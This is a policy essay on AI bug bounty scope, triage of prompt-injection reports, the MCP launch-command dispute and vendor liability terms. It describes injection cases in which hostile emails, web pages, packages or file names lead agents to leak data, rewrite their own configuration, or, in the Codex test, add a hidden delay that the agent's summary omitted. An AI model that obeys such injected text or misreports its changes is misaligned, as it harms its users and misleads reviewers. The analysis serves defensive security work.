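SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. Yet *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a prompt injection as an example of a qualifying flaw. In the example, an attacker's prompt makes the AI summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker, which is almost exactly the attack on the mail assistant.

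Google presumably excludes injections that users type into their own sessions and accepts indirect ones that harm someone else. The exclusion is ambiguous in the same way as OpenClaw's early one, and a researcher who saw only the short version of it might never file a valuable report.

#### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's published severity classification for AI flaws rates a prompt injection by its effect on another user and by how much that user has to do. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal the user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf with no interaction from the user, and Important if the attack needs one or more clicks. Microsoft does not count extracting a product's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) as a vulnerability.

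The leaked bank statement would probably be Critical under these rules, even though the user asked for a summary. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical although it also depended on the user asking Copilot a question, so ordinary use of the product apparently doesn't count as user interaction.

If the user also had to approve the outgoing message, the rating would presumably drop to Important, and the highest payment for manipulating Copilot's response would fall from $8,000 to $4,000. But approval may give little protection, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A vendor that lowers the rating of every attack that requires a click could end up paying less because it added a prompt that users approve without reading.

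Payment in the Microsoft program also depends on the flaw's technical category. A high-quality report of a critical flaw earns up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher who finds an injection has good reason to show everything it can lead to.

Microsoft's least predictable exclusion covers patterns for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Any vendor with a serious AI product is presumably always doing this for prompt injection, so Microsoft could apply this exclusion to almost any prompt injection report. Naming the patterns and saying when the exclusion ends would be fairer.

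#### Anthropic's user-enabled settings

Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure program on May 7 and sent people reporting flaws to its public bounty. The bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes "issues related to model content and responses". The rules don't mention prompt injection. A researcher who got past a permission prompt would have a good case for a bounty. But one who induced Claude to leak a file through an action that needed no permission couldn't be sure whether the flaw lay in the code or in the model's response.

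Anthropic is clearer about a mode in which Claude Code edits files in the working folder without asking. Other software on the computer may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. That reasoning depends on the user having chosen the mode, so it wouldn't apply to auto mode, a different setting that Anthropic has since made the default for many users.

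Anthropic may pay $100 for a flaw that results in a documentation change. Microsoft listed such flaws as out of scope in a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty that was open only to participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026. A small payment seems better. If a researcher finds that a help page describes protection the product doesn't provide, users benefit from the correction even if the code stays the same.

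#### Private programs for jailbreaks

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for some jailbreaks outside their public programs. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get its model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, more than three times what the public safety program pays for a hijacked agent. Participation was by invitation, and a confidentiality agreement covered all findings. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also describes an invitation-only program, which Anthropic said let it respond to submissions quickly. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its public program may therefore still care about them, although users can't learn much from a program whose findings are secret.

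### Scope by type of attack or by harm

A vendor can define its scope by naming attacks, such as prompt injection and model theft, or by naming harms, such as sending a user's mail to a stranger. Google has moved from the first approach toward the second. Google (2023) listed AI attacks, with examples in and out of scope. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still used a similar list of attacks in March 2025, but many entries also had a condition about harm. For instance, a prompt injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or property.

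According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two of Google's security managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The October 2025 program emphasizes a flaw's effects, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" and theft of sensitive data among those that qualify. A flaw counts as an AI issue if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it.

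Defining scope by harm covers attacks that nobody has named yet. It also matches the promises made to users, who care whether a stranger can read their mail, not what researchers call the method. Piao and colleagues counted 32 cases where a policy described an AI flaw by the security goal it violates, such as control over who can access data, and the flaw was in scope in 29 of them. That fits this approach but doesn't prove the wording made the difference, since a vendor that wants to exclude a flaw will naturally call it by its usual name.

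Defining scope by attack type also helps researchers, who often know which weakness they have found before they know what damage it could do. 0din, a separate bounty program covering several companies' models, sets a price for each technique, from $100 for extracting a system prompt to $15,000 for extracting a model's learned parameters. It pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, although most vendors' policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. A researcher can tell roughly what a finding is worth without building a complete attack on a user.

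If a vendor pays only for demonstrated harm, it may hear about weaknesses too late. Suppose a researcher discovers that web pages can imitate the mail assistant's internal messages but can't yet do anything harmful with this. The researcher might keep quiet until the vendor adds a feature that makes the trick valuable. A small reward for such weaknesses would encourage early reporting but also bring in more reports of little value.

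A scope based on harm also depends on which harms the vendor counts. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports of them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which may favor offensive or false output over quiet data theft. The gap is still large, and many people harmed by AI products may have nowhere useful to report the cause.

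The mail assistant's distorted summary shows how a serious harm could be left out of scope. A user who calls the false phone number loses money, but no private data has left the mailbox and no account has changed. The attack isn't a jailbreak either, because the user did nothing wrong. A reviewer at Google or Microsoft might treat it as a content problem, even though it has a clear attacker and victim.

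For most products, it is probably best to define the main scope by harm and give named attacks as examples. The vendor should then specify what happens to reports of false or misleading answers.

### What OpenAI's 50 percent rule leaves out

The OpenAI rule on hijacked agents requires an attack to be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. Consider an attack that works only 8 percent of the time. If an attacker uses it once against each of 10,000 users, the expected number of successes is

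0.08 × 10,000 = 800

By contrast, an attack that works 60 percent of the time but can reach only 50 people would succeed 30 times on average. Only this second attack meets the threshold, although the first would harm many more people. The rule measures how reliable an attack is against one target, but the total damage also depends on how much each success harms the victim and how many people the attacker can reach, and email makes it easy to reach many.

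An attacker targeting one particular victim can also try again. If each email independently has an 8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of nine succeeds is about 53 percent. A researcher might present all nine emails as one attack that works more than half the time. The announcement doesn't specify whether OpenAI would accept that.

The result of a test near the threshold depends partly on luck. If an attack's true success rate is 50 percent, a reviewer who tries it ten times will see fewer than five successes about 38 percent of the time. If the true rate is 30 percent, the reviewer will see five or more about 15 percent of the time. A vendor with a percentage rule should therefore state how many trials are required and who runs them.

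A fixed threshold may also exclude more attacks as models improve. Suppose further training reduces an attack's success rate from 60 to 40 percent, which puts it below the threshold and out of scope. The attack is still a serious problem, but the vendor no longer pays for reports of it.

OpenAI might still pay for the 8 percent attack. It considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and it can send reports to its security program. But a researcher deciding whether to keep working on a weak but promising attack can't count on either.

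#### Reasons for having a threshold

Thresholds reduce the work of triage (sorting and checking reports). If an attack works half the time, a reviewer needs 5 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 8 percent of the time, the reviewer needs 36, and estimating that rate to within two percentage points takes about 700 trials. A script can run these trials, but an engineer still has to set up the test and decide whether each success caused real harm.

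Vendors also receive many worthless reports. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source program on October 1 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. GitHub divided its bounty into public and private programs in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. These cases support requiring evidence that reviewers can check quickly. They don't show that valid attacks with low success rates are a burden. A vendor could require complete logs of 100 trials without requiring 50 successes.

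Duplicates are harder to handle. A researcher can reword one hostile email in hundreds of ways, and the vendor shouldn't have to pay for each version. Under Anthropic's rules, vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty, which goes to the first reporter. That works well for ordinary code, but with a language model, a vendor could say that every injection is caused by the model's failure to separate instructions from data, and so treat every injection report after the first as a duplicate.

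The strongest reason for a threshold is that fixes to a model may not generalize. If OpenAI trains a model to ignore one hostile email, a slightly different email may still work. OpenAI can also generate such attacks itself with GPT-Red, its attacking model, so it may learn little from paying a person for another attack with a low success rate.

This reason is much weaker when an attack gets past a limit enforced in code, such as the mail assistant's approval check, because one fix stops every email that uses the same gap. A single confirmed success proves that the gap exists, even if the model followed the instruction only 8 percent of the time.

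A vendor should set the success rate an attack must reach to qualify for a bounty according to what was supposed to stop the attack. One success should be enough against a limit enforced in code. For a defense that depends only on the model, the vendor can reasonably require a minimum rate, but should set it relative to the failure rate it has already published.

### Scope lines for the mail assistant

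The lines below follow the assistant's trust boundaries. The first five cover limits the vendor claims to enforce in code, so each requires only one success. The sixth covers the distorted answer, which the vendor lists as an accepted risk with a measured rate of 1 percent for a single attempt.

| Reported effect | Does the vendor pay? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A received message causes the assistant to send mail without approval, or to send something different from what the approval window showed | Yes, at the highest level | One success on default settings |
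| A received message causes the assistant to open a web address that carries private data out | Yes, at the highest level | One success on default settings |
| A web page gains access to the mailbox or to the user's logins | Yes, at the highest level | One success on default settings |
| A message or web page creates a saved rule, such as "forward all invoices" | Yes. The level depends on what the rule can do | One saved rule that the user didn't create |
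| One user of a shared mailbox reads another's conversations with the assistant | Yes, at the highest level | One success between two test accounts |
| A message or web page changes the answer the user reads | Only if the method works far more often than the published rate | Success on the first try in at least 10 of 100 test scenarios supplied by the vendor |
| A user gets the assistant to write offensive text in their own session | No. The vendor takes these reports through a content form | None |
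| Someone who already has the user's password reads the mailbox | No. This is outside the threat model | None |

Under the sixth line, the vendor pays for evidence that its published rate is too low. One more email that fools the model adds little, because the vendor has already told users that this happens. But if a researcher finds a method that works in 10 scenarios out of 100, this shows that the risk may be ten times what users were told. The vendor should then update its accepted-risk entry, even if it can't fix the model quickly.

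The first line doesn't cover a user who approves a hostile message after seeing the correct address and text. The vendor should accept unpaid reports of such cases, because a large number would suggest that people aren't reading the window. It also shouldn't lower a reward because the user asked for a summary, since that is the normal way to use the product.

Reports involving users who have turned on automatic sending need a separate rule. If the user allows it only to approved addresses, any message sent to another address is in scope, because code was supposed to prevent it. If the user allows sending to anyone, a report that a hostile email triggered a message is out of scope, because the email bypassed no limit and the vendor has accepted that risk. This exclusion is fair only while the setting is off by default and its warning describes this kind of theft. If the vendor turns the setting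 on by default, it should pay for these reports.

The policy also needs a few general terms:

- **Duplicates.** Two reports are duplicates if the same source of text reaches the same action through the same missing check. Different wording doesn't make a new flaw, but a different route does.
- **Known issues.** The vendor doesn't pay for an issue already on its list unless the report shows a worse effect or a route the entry doesn't describe. The list as it stood on the day of the report decides.
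- **The model's supplier.** If the flaw lies in a model the vendor licenses from another company, the vendor passes the report on and tells the researcher.
- **Testing.** Researchers send hostile mail only to mailboxes they own or that the vendor provides.

The term about suppliers means researchers don't have to guess which company is responsible for a flaw. Microsoft asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. This works if they can tell where the flaw is, but a researcher who sees only the mail assistant may not know which model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward such reports or disclose which AI services they depend on.

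Finally, the vendor has to decide how to treat new features. Anthropic treats products in preview or beta as non-core for their first month. A vendor may want that time to fix obvious problems before paying outsiders to find them. OpenAI plans short campaigns with extra money for researchers who test newly launched features, according to Pogorelec. If the mail assistant gains the ability to make phone calls, OpenAI's approach suits it better, because attackers can use the new feature from the first day. The vendor should add a line for unauthorized calls before it turns the feature on.

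## Answering reports with "expected behavior"

"Expected behavior" is a fair answer to a security report only if someone could have expected the behavior from what the vendor had published. Google gave this answer about the backdoor in Antigravity, and Anthropic gave a similar one about TrustFall. Neither vendor's published wording clearly supported its answer. A vendor without a fixed procedure for these decisions will be tempted to call any behavior expected if it is awkward to fix.

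### A triage procedure

The reviewer should answer three questions, using the documents and screens as they stood on the day of the report:

1. Did the attack cross a documented boundary?
2. Would a user who had read the documents and the prompt have expected the result?
3. Can the vendor fix it, or only those who build on the product?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes: a fix with an advisory (a public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy), an entry in the list of accepted risks, a correction to the documents or the warning, or a rejection with reasons.

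| Boundary crossed? | Would an informed user expect it? | Who can fix it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | The vendor | Fix it and publish an advisory |
| No | No | The vendor | Fix it, publish an advisory and add the missing boundary to the contract |
| No | No | Only those who build on the product | Correct the documents or warning, and alert the builders |
| No | Yes, but an attacker can still use it to harm the user | Nobody, or the vendor at too high a cost | Record an accepted risk |
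| No | Yes, and it harms only the person doing it or needs an attacker outside the threat model | No fix is needed | Reject with reasons |

Reviewers are most likely to make mistakes when a boundary is missing because nobody thought of it. Suppose the mail assistant's vendor adds the power to archive messages, and a hostile email gets the assistant to archive a fraud alert from the user's bank before the user sees it. The vendor's boundary table covers sending mail, opening web addresses and saving rules, but not archiving, so the attack crosses no documented line. Closing the report because the feature is meant to archive mail would be a mistake, since nobody who had read the documents would expect a stranger to decide which messages they see. The vendor can add a check in code, so it should do that and publish an advisory.

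Reviewers are poor judges of what users expect, because they know how the product works. It would take little effort to show the relevant screen to a few employees from other departments and ask them what could go wrong if they accepted.

Sometimes it is harder to tell whether the vendor can fix a flaw. Suppose another company builds a booking service on the mail assistant, and its web form lets anyone add an address to the list of approved recipients. The assistant's send function works as documented, and only the booking company can repair the form. But if ten companies make the same mistake, the vendor should suspect its own documentation or the function's design. Something similar happened with MCP.

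### The launch command in MCP

An application can connect to an MCP server over a network or through stdio (standard input and output), a channel between two programs on the same computer. With stdio, the application launches the server itself, according to MCP's draft specification. To do this, it needs a command naming the program to start, usually read from a configuration file. Developers add stdio support with MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which run the command they are given.

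In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. An attacker who can influence the configuration can therefore run any program on the machine, with the privileges of the application that launched it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary whose author promotes a competing security gateway, counts ten official SDKs with the same behavior.

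OX had contacted Anthropic, which created MCP, on January 7. In the reply flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called the behavior an explicit part of how stdio servers work and wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". It left input checking to developers and, by OX's account, declined to change the protocol. Anthropic had given MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation the month before OX made contact, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reported that the company was still responsible for maintaining the SDKs.

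### How OX estimated the exposure

OX's headline figures were more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. According to flyingpenguin, MCP's Python SDK had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM (a program that connects applications to many language models) had 57 million, and FastMCP (a toolkit for building MCP servers) had 22 million. These total 152 million, so they are presumably the source of OX's download figure. Downloads greatly overstate installations, because build servers may fetch the same package every time they test a change. Installing a package that depends on the SDK can also download the SDK, so one installation can count twice.

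The count of 7,374 vulnerable public servers is better supported than the estimate of 200,000. OX found the 7,374 through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The estimate is about 27 times as large, and OX doesn't show how it was derived in its summary, advisory or technical post. According to the commentary, OX also took over thousands of servers, but OX claims to have run commands on six live platforms.

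Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 internet addresses by April 28, and more than 21,000 servers by May 6. These counts can't confirm OX's estimate, because Censys counted servers that anyone can reach over the internet, while OX was concerned with applications that launch servers locally. A programmer's laptop running a vulnerable coding tool normally wouldn't appear in either of Censys' counts.

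### CVEs in products built on MCP

OX Security made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 products that received CVEs. OX rated the flaws in Upsonic and Flowise high and the other ten critical.

| How outside text reached the launch command | Products and CVEs |
|---|---|
| An MCP settings screen or a direct network request | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
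| Extra arguments to a program on the product's allowlist | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| A web page that led the agent to edit its own MCP configuration | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| An altered request that used a connection type missing from the screen | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |

Some of these products required a login, but Bisheng let anyone register. OX's April summary marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, while Tom's Hardware listed DocsGPT as unpatched. Both may have been right about DocsGPT, since OX's advisory notes a patch on the official DocsGPT website but still lists the latest downloadable version as affected. Upsonic's developers added a warning.

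The advisory also has entries for five products without a CVE, but names only two. One is LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications. Its makers designed it to run locally, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet, and a visitor could take one over without logging in. OX reported this on January 11 and got its first direct acknowledgment on March 18. The other is Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory. OX ran commands on Letta's production servers, and Letta has since patched its own website.

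OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but the demonstration in its technical post began with the victim copying a prompt from the attacker's website. Windsurf then read a hostile version of the page, changed its own configuration and started the attacker's program without user approval.

### The case for Anthropic's answer

The feature is meant to launch programs, so a developer who passes it a program's name should expect that program to start, even if the name came from a stranger. LangChain, which makes an adapter between MCP and its own agent framework, likewise told OX that application authors must check input from untrusted sources.

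It is also hard to see how the SDK could check that a program is an MCP server before running it, because the check consists of exchanging messages with the program, and a program can only answer while it is running. OX points out that the command runs first and fails afterwards, which is alarming but would be true of any such design.

A developer of agent software made a stronger point in the comments at Tom's Hardware. Restricting the command achieves little if the attacker also supplies the server, because the malicious code can go in the server. This applies to another OX experiment, in which nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted OX's test server. A marketplace can inspect the servers it distributes, but an SDK can't distinguish a malicious server from a useful one by its launch command.

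OX's own evidence weakens the case for one of its proposed fixes, an allowlist of commands in the SDK. Flowise already had an allowlist and removed special characters. OX bypassed both protections in one step because a permitted program could run other commands. Programs useful for starting MCP servers tend to have this ability, so an official allowlist could easily have the same weakness.

OX also proposed a "dangerous mode" flag that developers would have to set before using commands that vary. The SDK receives only the finished command, so it usually can't distinguish one written by a programmer from one a stranger typed into a form. OX's sample code sets the flag on a fixed, harmless command. If every product needed the flag, developers would presumably copy it from the documentation without thinking.

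### The case for OX's complaint

Developers of a dozen products let untrusted input reach the launch command, and OX lists five earlier CVEs that other researchers obtained for related flaws. When so many developers make the same mistake, the SDK is probably too easy to misuse. The 13 identical flaws in OpenClaw's sender checks supported a similar argument for one shared check.

OX complains that nothing in the SDK warned developers when they made the mistake. In a language model product, untrusted text can also reach a configuration file by routes a programmer wouldn't think of as user input. In Windsurf, for example, the model wrote the file.

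MCP could adopt a compromise like the fix for SQL injection. Databases still run commands, but parameterized queries keep untrusted data separate from them. The nearest equivalent for MCP is a list of approved servers. Users choose a server by name, and the application looks up the command. OX made a similar suggestion to Anthropic, and Cantina, a security firm that analyzed the dispute, recommends such a list to companies that use MCP. The SDKs could make this the easiest option and keep the free-form launch function for developers who need it.

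Such a change wouldn't have automatically fixed existing products, because developers who had built a free-form settings screen would still have had to replace it. OX overstates its case when it promises instant protection for every downstream product. But a safer default would probably have prevented some later mistakes, and Anthropic didn't explain in its reply why there shouldn't be one.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, but treats the number of OX's successful attacks as evidence that they are failing to meet that responsibility. It adds that GitHub's installation resisted OX's tests, so a product can use MCP and still control what gets installed. These results support both sides, since they show that developers can control installation and that most of those OX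 tested had not.

### MCP's current trust model

The summary of the MCP project's security policy lists problems that count as vulnerabilities when a flaw in the specification or an official SDK causes them. These include authentication bypasses, injection bugs, sandbox escapes, leaked access tokens and access to another customer's data. The full trust model and the complete list of intentional behaviors are in a separate file, but the summary explains one of the most common intentional behaviors, attacks between the two programs joined by stdio.

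The SDK's stdio transport does not protect the client and server from each other. A malicious server can already run code because the user started it, and a malicious client already controls the server it launched. The maintainers therefore reject reports whose only effect is that one program crashes, stalls or overloads the other. A report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the same code through an MCP network connection, or if the flaw results in a sandbox escape. Because "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation themselves.

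This entry is good by the triage procedure's standards because it gives a reason and the exceptions. But it covers two programs that are already connected, while OX's complaint was about who may choose the program. The summary should address that with a line such as "The SDK runs the launch command without checking it. Never let untrusted text supply any part of it."

Another of the project's documents, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), does set rules for launching servers. It is written for developers, server operators and security professionals. According to Cantina, it requires applications with one-click setup of local servers to show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. Cantina also quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from March 31, two weeks before OX published: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

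Approval is a safeguard only if the person approving is the one who would be harmed. A laptop user who accepts a command owns the files at risk, but the person filling in the settings screen on a public LangFlow server may be the attacker, who would approve the command. A rule written for desktop applications therefore did not cover many of the products on OX's list.

### The procedure applied to MCP

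In the SDKs, the attack crossed no documented boundary, since the specification describes launching a program. A developer who had read the specification would expect the command to run, but might not notice that a settings screen had given strangers access to it. Anthropic could make future mistakes less likely, but only the developers using the SDKs could fix products already in use. Anthropic was entitled to reject the label "vulnerability", but it still needed to correct the documents and alert those developers.

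The vendors of most of the products needed to ship a fix and publish an advisory, even though the SDK did what its documentation described. A visitor to a web application who takes over its server has crossed a boundary that any operator would expect to hold.

OX names 13 projects and companies whose maintainers dismissed its findings as expected behavior, and sorts their reasons into three kinds. Some said their product exists to let users run code. Others said they supply only the connection and developers must secure what they build on it. The rest relied on a sandbox that keeps an attacker away from other users' data. OX accepts that this protects the data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks. A vendor that gives the sandbox as its reason should therefore record stolen computing power as an accepted risk,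 or limit how much one user can consume.

flyingpenguin quotes Google's reply about Gemini CLI as "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term." Users had no near-term fix to wait for, so "accepted risk" would have been a more accurate label than "known issue." Cursor replied that its behavior was by design because the user must accept any edit to the configuration file. An earlier Cursor advisory, which Cantina discusses, had treated the same kind of edit as a flaw when the agent could make it without approval. These positions are consistent, but OX found that coding tools may ask for approval without the user knowing what the new configuration contains. In that case the user can't have expected the result, and the approval prompt needs correcting.

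### Codex and a malicious package

NVIDIA was one of the companies that dismissed OX's findings, which in its case concerned an agent toolkit. It had been on the reporting side of a similar dispute in July 2025, when its security testers sent OpenAI a report about Codex. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the test, in which a malicious package used by a programmer's project wrote a file of project instructions that Codex trusted. When the programmer asked for a different greeting, Codex instead added a five-minute delay to the program, and its summary for reviewers did not mention the delay.

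OpenAI asked how much the attack added to the risk of an ordinary malicious package, and whether reviewers could see the changed lines. On August 19, it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise that risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the package could already run code in the project's environment.

The package had already crossed every boundary that the attack crossed. Programmers know that a malicious package can damage a project, but they may not know that it can also make the agent's summary mislead them. Someone who reads the summary instead of the code is then relying on a check that doesn't work. Under the procedure, OpenAI should have recorded an accepted risk with a plain instruction to read the changed lines before accepting them. This would have taken much less work than a fix, and programmers can follow the instruction.

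### Declined reports about Copilot

The security engineer John Russell published four reports about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined. According to TecnetOne, a security company, one report concerned prompt injection that exposed the system prompt. The blog HackingPassion lists others in which Russell bypassed a file upload restriction and ran commands in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

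The verdict may be right in every case, but each needs its own reason. Microsoft could reject the report of a leaked system prompt by citing its published rules, which exclude such leaks. The upload restriction is a boundary if Microsoft relies on it to protect someone, and otherwise just a limit that users can get around in their own sessions. Running commands inside a sandbox is expected if the sandbox exists for that purpose, but not if the commands reach another customer's data. Microsoft also lists a case where the model only pretends to run code, which looks similar from outside. A researcher who receives the same sentence for all of these can't tell whether Microsoft failed to reproduce the result or reproduced it and considered it harmless.

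The vendor of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, gave a clearer answer when the security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records the vendor's view that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, the VS Code feature that restricts untrusted folders, should mitigate it. This answer relies on a documented boundary that others can examine. Someone who trusts a folder may still not expect a file name to contain commands, so the vendor could reasonably have added that example to the documentation.

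Tenable needed four weeks to find a channel for the report. It asked GitHub for a contact on July 9, 2025, and GitHub referred it to the bounty platform HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6, Tenable noticed that the assistant's newly published source code included instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, and submitted the report there.

### Documented behavior and the CVE program

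The CVE program authorizes organizations called CVE numbering authorities to assign identifiers, and many vendors are the authority for their own products. A vendor that considers a behavior intended can therefore often initially decide not to assign it a CVE. Researchers can contest this decision, and the program can mark a CVE record as disputed when the vendor and the finder disagree.

When the MCP maintainers handle a report as a security advisory, the project gets a CVE identifier through GitHub, which is a numbering authority. OX Security's list shows that whether a problem gets a CVE can depend on what counts as expected behavior. Among the coding tools where OX found the configuration problem, only Windsurf received a CVE, which was rated critical. The others asked the user for at least one approval, and OX writes that those tools don't consider a change the user has allowed to be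 a vulnerability.

So the absence of a CVE is weak evidence that a product is safe. It may mean that nobody found a flaw, that the vendor regards the behavior as documented, or that nobody completed the paperwork. Security teams often use scanners that match installed software against the CVE catalog, and these miss every flaw without an entry. A company that relied on such a scanner could have patched LiteLLM promptly and left a public LangFlow server open to strangers.

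A CVE for the MCP SDKs might not have helped much either. A scanner would have flagged every product that contained an SDK, including those that launch only one fixed program. With no corrected version to install, many teams would have had to ignore the alert. Separate CVEs for the products were more useful because each identified a place where an attacker could get in. But developers of other products got no alert that they might have made the same mistake.

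### Changing the product or the documents silently

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise using MCP adapters, especially those using stdio, "with caution". SecurityWeek and flyingpenguin describe this as a quiet update. The advice is correct but doesn't tell developers what to be careful about. Developers who had already built a product had no reason to reread the page.

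An advisory would have reached some of them, because many developers subscribe to security notices for the packages they use. It could have included instructions to search their code for places where outside text reaches the launch command, one of the checks Cantina recommends. Under MCP's current policy, when one SDK has a flaw, its maintainers coordinate with those of the other SDKs so that fixes and notices can come out together. The project could use the same channels to warn about misuse, even when it has no defect to fix.

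Silent fixes cause different problems. Suppose the mail assistant's vendor declines the report about archived fraud alerts, then adds an approval step for archiving in the next version and describes it as a usability improvement. Companies that have postponed the update don't learn that there is a security reason to install it. Users who may have missed a fraud alert don't know to look in their archive. Makers of other mail assistants don't hear about a flaw they may share. The researcher's record still lists the finding as rejected, even though it led to a change in the product.

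A vendor can reasonably delay an advisory until most customers have the fix, because an advisory helps attackers find the flaw and some customers take weeks to update. This does not justify never publishing one. The case for delay is weaker when the vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers, because every customer gets the fix at once. Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak although customers had nothing to install.

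### A public entry for each declined report

When a vendor declines a report, it should publish a dated entry that gives the reason. Often the finder has to publish this record instead. NVIDIA and Tenable both published timelines and the vendor's explanation, but readers then depend on one party's account of a disagreement. The entry below is for the mail assistant and describes the attack only by its effect.

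| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Received and answered | November 3 and November 12, 2026 |
| Reported effect | A user can get the assistant to display the vendor's standing instructions |
| Version and settings | Version 4.2, default settings |
| Reproduced? | Yes, in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Decision | Rejected |
| Reason | The instructions contain no passwords or personal data, and no security check depends on keeping them secret. The contract does not list them as a protected asset |
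| What would change the decision | Evidence that reading them lets someone send mail without approval or read another user's mail |
| Changes since the report | On November 20, the vendor added a sentence to the help page stating that users may be able to see the instructions |
| Finder | Named with permission |

The line on reproduction prevents a common misunderstanding about whether the vendor couldn't reproduce the behavior or reproduced it and considers it acceptable. The researcher would reply differently in each case. The line on what would change the decision gives the researcher something to test. If someone later shows that the displayed instructions include the access key for a mailbox, the vendor can reopen the case without arguing about what its first reply meant.

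Vendors that receive hundreds of machine-written reports can publish one entry per distinct claim and add the date each time someone reports it again. A spam report with no testable claim needs no entry. If twenty people independently report the same rejected claim, that is good evidence that users don't expect the behavior, and the vendor should revisit the documents or the warning.

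## Who pays when an accepted risk causes harm

An accepted-risk entry describes what could go wrong, but it doesn't determine who pays for the harm. Suppose the mail assistant forwards the bank statement and the thief uses it to take $9,000 from the user. The vendor might owe the user that money or nothing, whether or not it documented the risk. Liability depends on the terms of service, in which vendors try to leave most of the loss with the user, and on how much of that the law allows.

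### Consumer terms

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for agents' actions and for "content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes reviewing the agents' communications. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user responsible for "all Actions". Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of Copilot (2025) go furthest, making users "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences".

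The companies don't promise security either. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. Anthropic explicitly disclaims warranties of security and privacy, and Microsoft provides its consumer services "with all faults".

All of them then cap what a user can recover. The table shows each cap for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year and for someone who pays nothing. The figure for Google's cap comes from Loyal Agents, a project that compared consumer AI terms in April 2026.

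| Company | Cap on liability | Paying user | Free user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | $100 |
| Anthropic | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | $100 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 | $200 |
| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $20 | $10 |

Even the highest of these would cover less than 3 percent of the $9,000. Microsoft (2026) lists no change to its cap in its summary of the changes that took effect on September 30. According to the contract tracker ConductAtlas, Google's terms don't limit liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct, an exception that matters for security.

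Anthropic and Microsoft also ask consumers for an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's costs if someone else makes a claim over their use of the product. If an assistant covered by these terms leaked a friend's letter about an illness and the friend sued the company, the company could try to recover its costs from the user. OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity.

OpenAI's American users also agree to bring disputes individually, and to take them to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days or use a small claims court. Few lawyers would take a case worth $240, and the agreement bars users from combining thousands of such cases into a class action that might be worth bringing.

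#### Whose action was it?

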